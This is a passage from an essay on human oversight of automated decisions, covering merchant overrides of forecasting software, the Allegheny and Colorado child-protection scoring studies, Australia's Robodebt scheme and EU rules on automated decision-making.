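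Overrides increased profits on parts whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining parts, a difference not visible in the average. This is probably because a new part has little sales history, while a merchant may know that the car it fits will soon reach the age at which that part wears out. For an old part, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

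A second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), compared full automation with letting merchants change the sales forecast before the software calculated how much stock to hold. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% overall.

The two experiments involved different decisions, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that people should correct a system's inputs and leave its outputs alone. That would make sense, because a merchant who knows something about demand can contribute it without also having to calculate stock levels. To test it, an experiment would have to give merchants the same information about the same parts and randomise whether they could change the inputs or the outputs.

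The second experiment does show how good a correction has to be. Let *ε* be the error in the software's forecast and *η* the merchant's change to it. The variance of the remaining error is

Var(*ε* + *η*) = Var(*ε*) + Var(*η*) + 2Cov(*ε*, *η*)

Every change adds some noise, which is the second term. The forecast becomes steadier only if the changes tend to counter the software's errors strongly enough for the third term to outweigh the second. According to Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants' changes added a variance of 2,361, and their covariance with the software's errors was −2,065. The covariance counts twice, so the total variance fell by about 1,768.

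When a merchant raised a forecast by 10 units, the original had been about 8.7 units too low on average. The break-even figure is 5, since a forecast that was 5 units too low would end up 5 units too high after the same adjustment. People with useful private knowledge can therefore still make forecasts worse by overreacting to it.

The benefit was concentrated in a few products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the parts by the previous year's gross profit and divided them into ten equal groups. The top group accounted for 66% of the total gain from the merchants' changes, and the top two together for 97%. In two of the lower groups, automation alone clearly earned more than automation with merchants' changes. If merchants had reviewed only the top three groups, they would have reviewed 70% fewer products and the chain would have gained about 107% as much as it did from a review of everything.

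The chain would need to test that rule on new data, because groups picked after seeing the results look better than they are. It could sort the parts in advance by last year's profit, then randomise the arrangement within each group. This is a better way to decide what to automate first than asking which products feel safe.

Letting merchants choose where to intervene works less well. They changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin parts and 79% of established low-margin parts, but their changes increased profits only on the high-margin ones. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a worse pattern among store managers, who followed the software least when its forecasts were most precise, and most when demand was hard to predict and their own judgement would have been most useful. The suggested explanation is that people do easy tasks themselves and look for help with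 hard ones. If so, a manager using rota software might rewrite its schedules for ordinary weeks but accept those for public holidays unchanged.

Some overrides that look like mistakes serve a purpose the software doesn't take into account. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, which covers 19,417 combinations of products and supermarkets, found that store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. This spreads out the work of unpacking and shelving, but a system that counts only the cost of stock would treat it as an error.

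People may also be more willing to accept software that uses what they know. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment with a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but less so once it included their own forecasts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the workers' forecasts are.

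### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program has used public records about the family to estimate the risk to the child, which it gives staff as a score from 1 to 20. If the program estimates a high enough risk that the child will have to leave home, it flags the case for mandatory investigation. Staff can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

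For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. For example, database queries returned zeros for families that had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the actions they had taken. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores as an experiment would have been unethical.

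Staff took the program into account but didn't follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated 66% of all cases that appeared on screen with a flag, and 57% of those where the flag was wrong. They rejected the other 43% of wrong flags, even though they needed permission to do so.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those they visited in the second.

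The comparison counts a score as "wrong" if it differs from what the program should have calculated, but even the correct calculation could misjudge a family. When staff rejected a wrong flag, their decision matched the repaired program's result, but they may still have been mistaken about the child.

Still, the Allegheny staff did much better than the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study, probably because they had other information. They had heard the call and could open the records that the faulty queries had missed. London's call takers, by contrast, had lost their independent view of the ambulances when they needed it. The Allegheny staff had also learned the job before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

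Staff were compensating for the fault one case at a time, but nobody identified it while it was happening. The county might have found it sooner by reviewing a sample of overrides each month for a common cause.

### What happens to the children nobody visits

The Allegheny records contain little information about families the county didn't visit. When staff wrongly dismiss a report, the mistake appears only if someone reports the child again or the child is obviously harmed. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, got around this problem by linking a Colorado county's child protection records to statewide hospital records.

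A randomised trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. A program calculated the score mainly from the family's history, without access to the new allegation. Workers were free to ignore the score.

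The teams investigated about the same share of reports with or without the score, but children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index that combined injuries with other possible signs of abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = .046), though the effect was stronger among the children with the most hospital visits.

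Surprisingly, the teams didn't send more investigators to children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score led them to talk more often about siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation, which it left out or summarised poorly. A clinic that judged its software by how often people follow it would miss this kind of benefit.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the program had decided alone. The trial couldn't test this, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. They took the families whose scores the workers hadn't seen and supposed the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. Where the workers' decision matched this rule, Grimon and Mills used the real outcome. Where the workers had investigated a family and the rule would not have, they assumed the child would have been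 just as safe without an investigation. For children whom only the rule would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits.

Even with these generous assumptions, the program alone did no better than people using it, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. The abstract's claim that the combination would outperform automation is a little too strong, because the difference in harm wasn't statistically significant. The program also can't read the complaint. Software that could might do better, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

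Requiring workers to investigate the highest scores would probably not add much either. Among children who scored 20 and got no visit, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Workers who could see the score were already finding most of the children such a rule would protect.

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the program as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it, ten years after staff began using it. The recommendation stage, often seen as a step towards automatic action, has become permanent here. Automating the decision would be hard to justify, because the county would have to show that the program rarely misses a child in danger. To do that, it would have to visit a random sample of the families it had decided to leave alone, or follow all of them in hospital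 records for years.

### When the person affected has to object

Australia's government did the opposite with Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The scheme checked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Previously, compliance officers investigated discrepancies and could obtain pay records from employers. Robodebt instead sent recipients a request to explain the discrepancy, and could calculate a debt from the tax figures if they didn't reply or their explanation wasn't accepted.

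Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, often a year, and the system spread the income evenly across them. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The calculation would wrongly show her earning A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits and earned nothing.

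An officer with the recipient's payslips would have seen the mistake immediately. Robodebt instead worked like a veto stage in which the person receiving the bill had to stop it. She might have moved house and never received the letter, or no longer have payslips from years before. An approval step depends on the information and power of the person who performs it, and the people Robodebt relied on often lacked both.

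In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that using averaged income to calculate debts was inconsistent with the law. A pilot could have measured how many debts were wrong, but it couldn't have made them lawful. Having officers merely approve the same calculation would have added little protection.

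The government did receive some feedback from a review tribunal, whose members began rejecting debts based on averaged income in 2017. It neither appealed against those decisions nor applied their reasoning to other people's debts. In 2020, it agreed to repay about A$720 million on some 470,000 debts. It could return the money, but the commission also heard about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

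### Where European law draws the line

In European law, people's rights depend partly on whether an automated system advises or decides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

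Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if an organisation employs someone just to click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Ruth accepted all 100 rotas without reading them, so her approval would not count as a review.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the idea to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the rules on automated decisions would not have protected the woman, because the bank hadn't done the processing and SCHUFA hadn't made the decision.

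The court didn't say what share of scores a bank has to follow before it draws on them strongly. The case was an extreme one, because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Allegheny's staff, who investigated 66% of flagged cases, would be much harder to classify if the same law applied. A high acceptance rate doesn't settle whether an organisation draws strongly on its scores, but evidence from seeded errors would help it show that its reviewers can change the outcome.

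Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires systems the Act classifies as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't require reviewers to catch any particular share of errors, so a system could have the required controls and a reviewer who never uses them.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

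The listed uses include judging who qualifies for public benefits, scoring credit, dispatching emergency services, and allocating work based on someone's behaviour or personal traits. Rota software that considers only contracts, leave and qualifications may therefore not be covered, but software that gives the best weekends to nurses who rarely call in sick probably would be.
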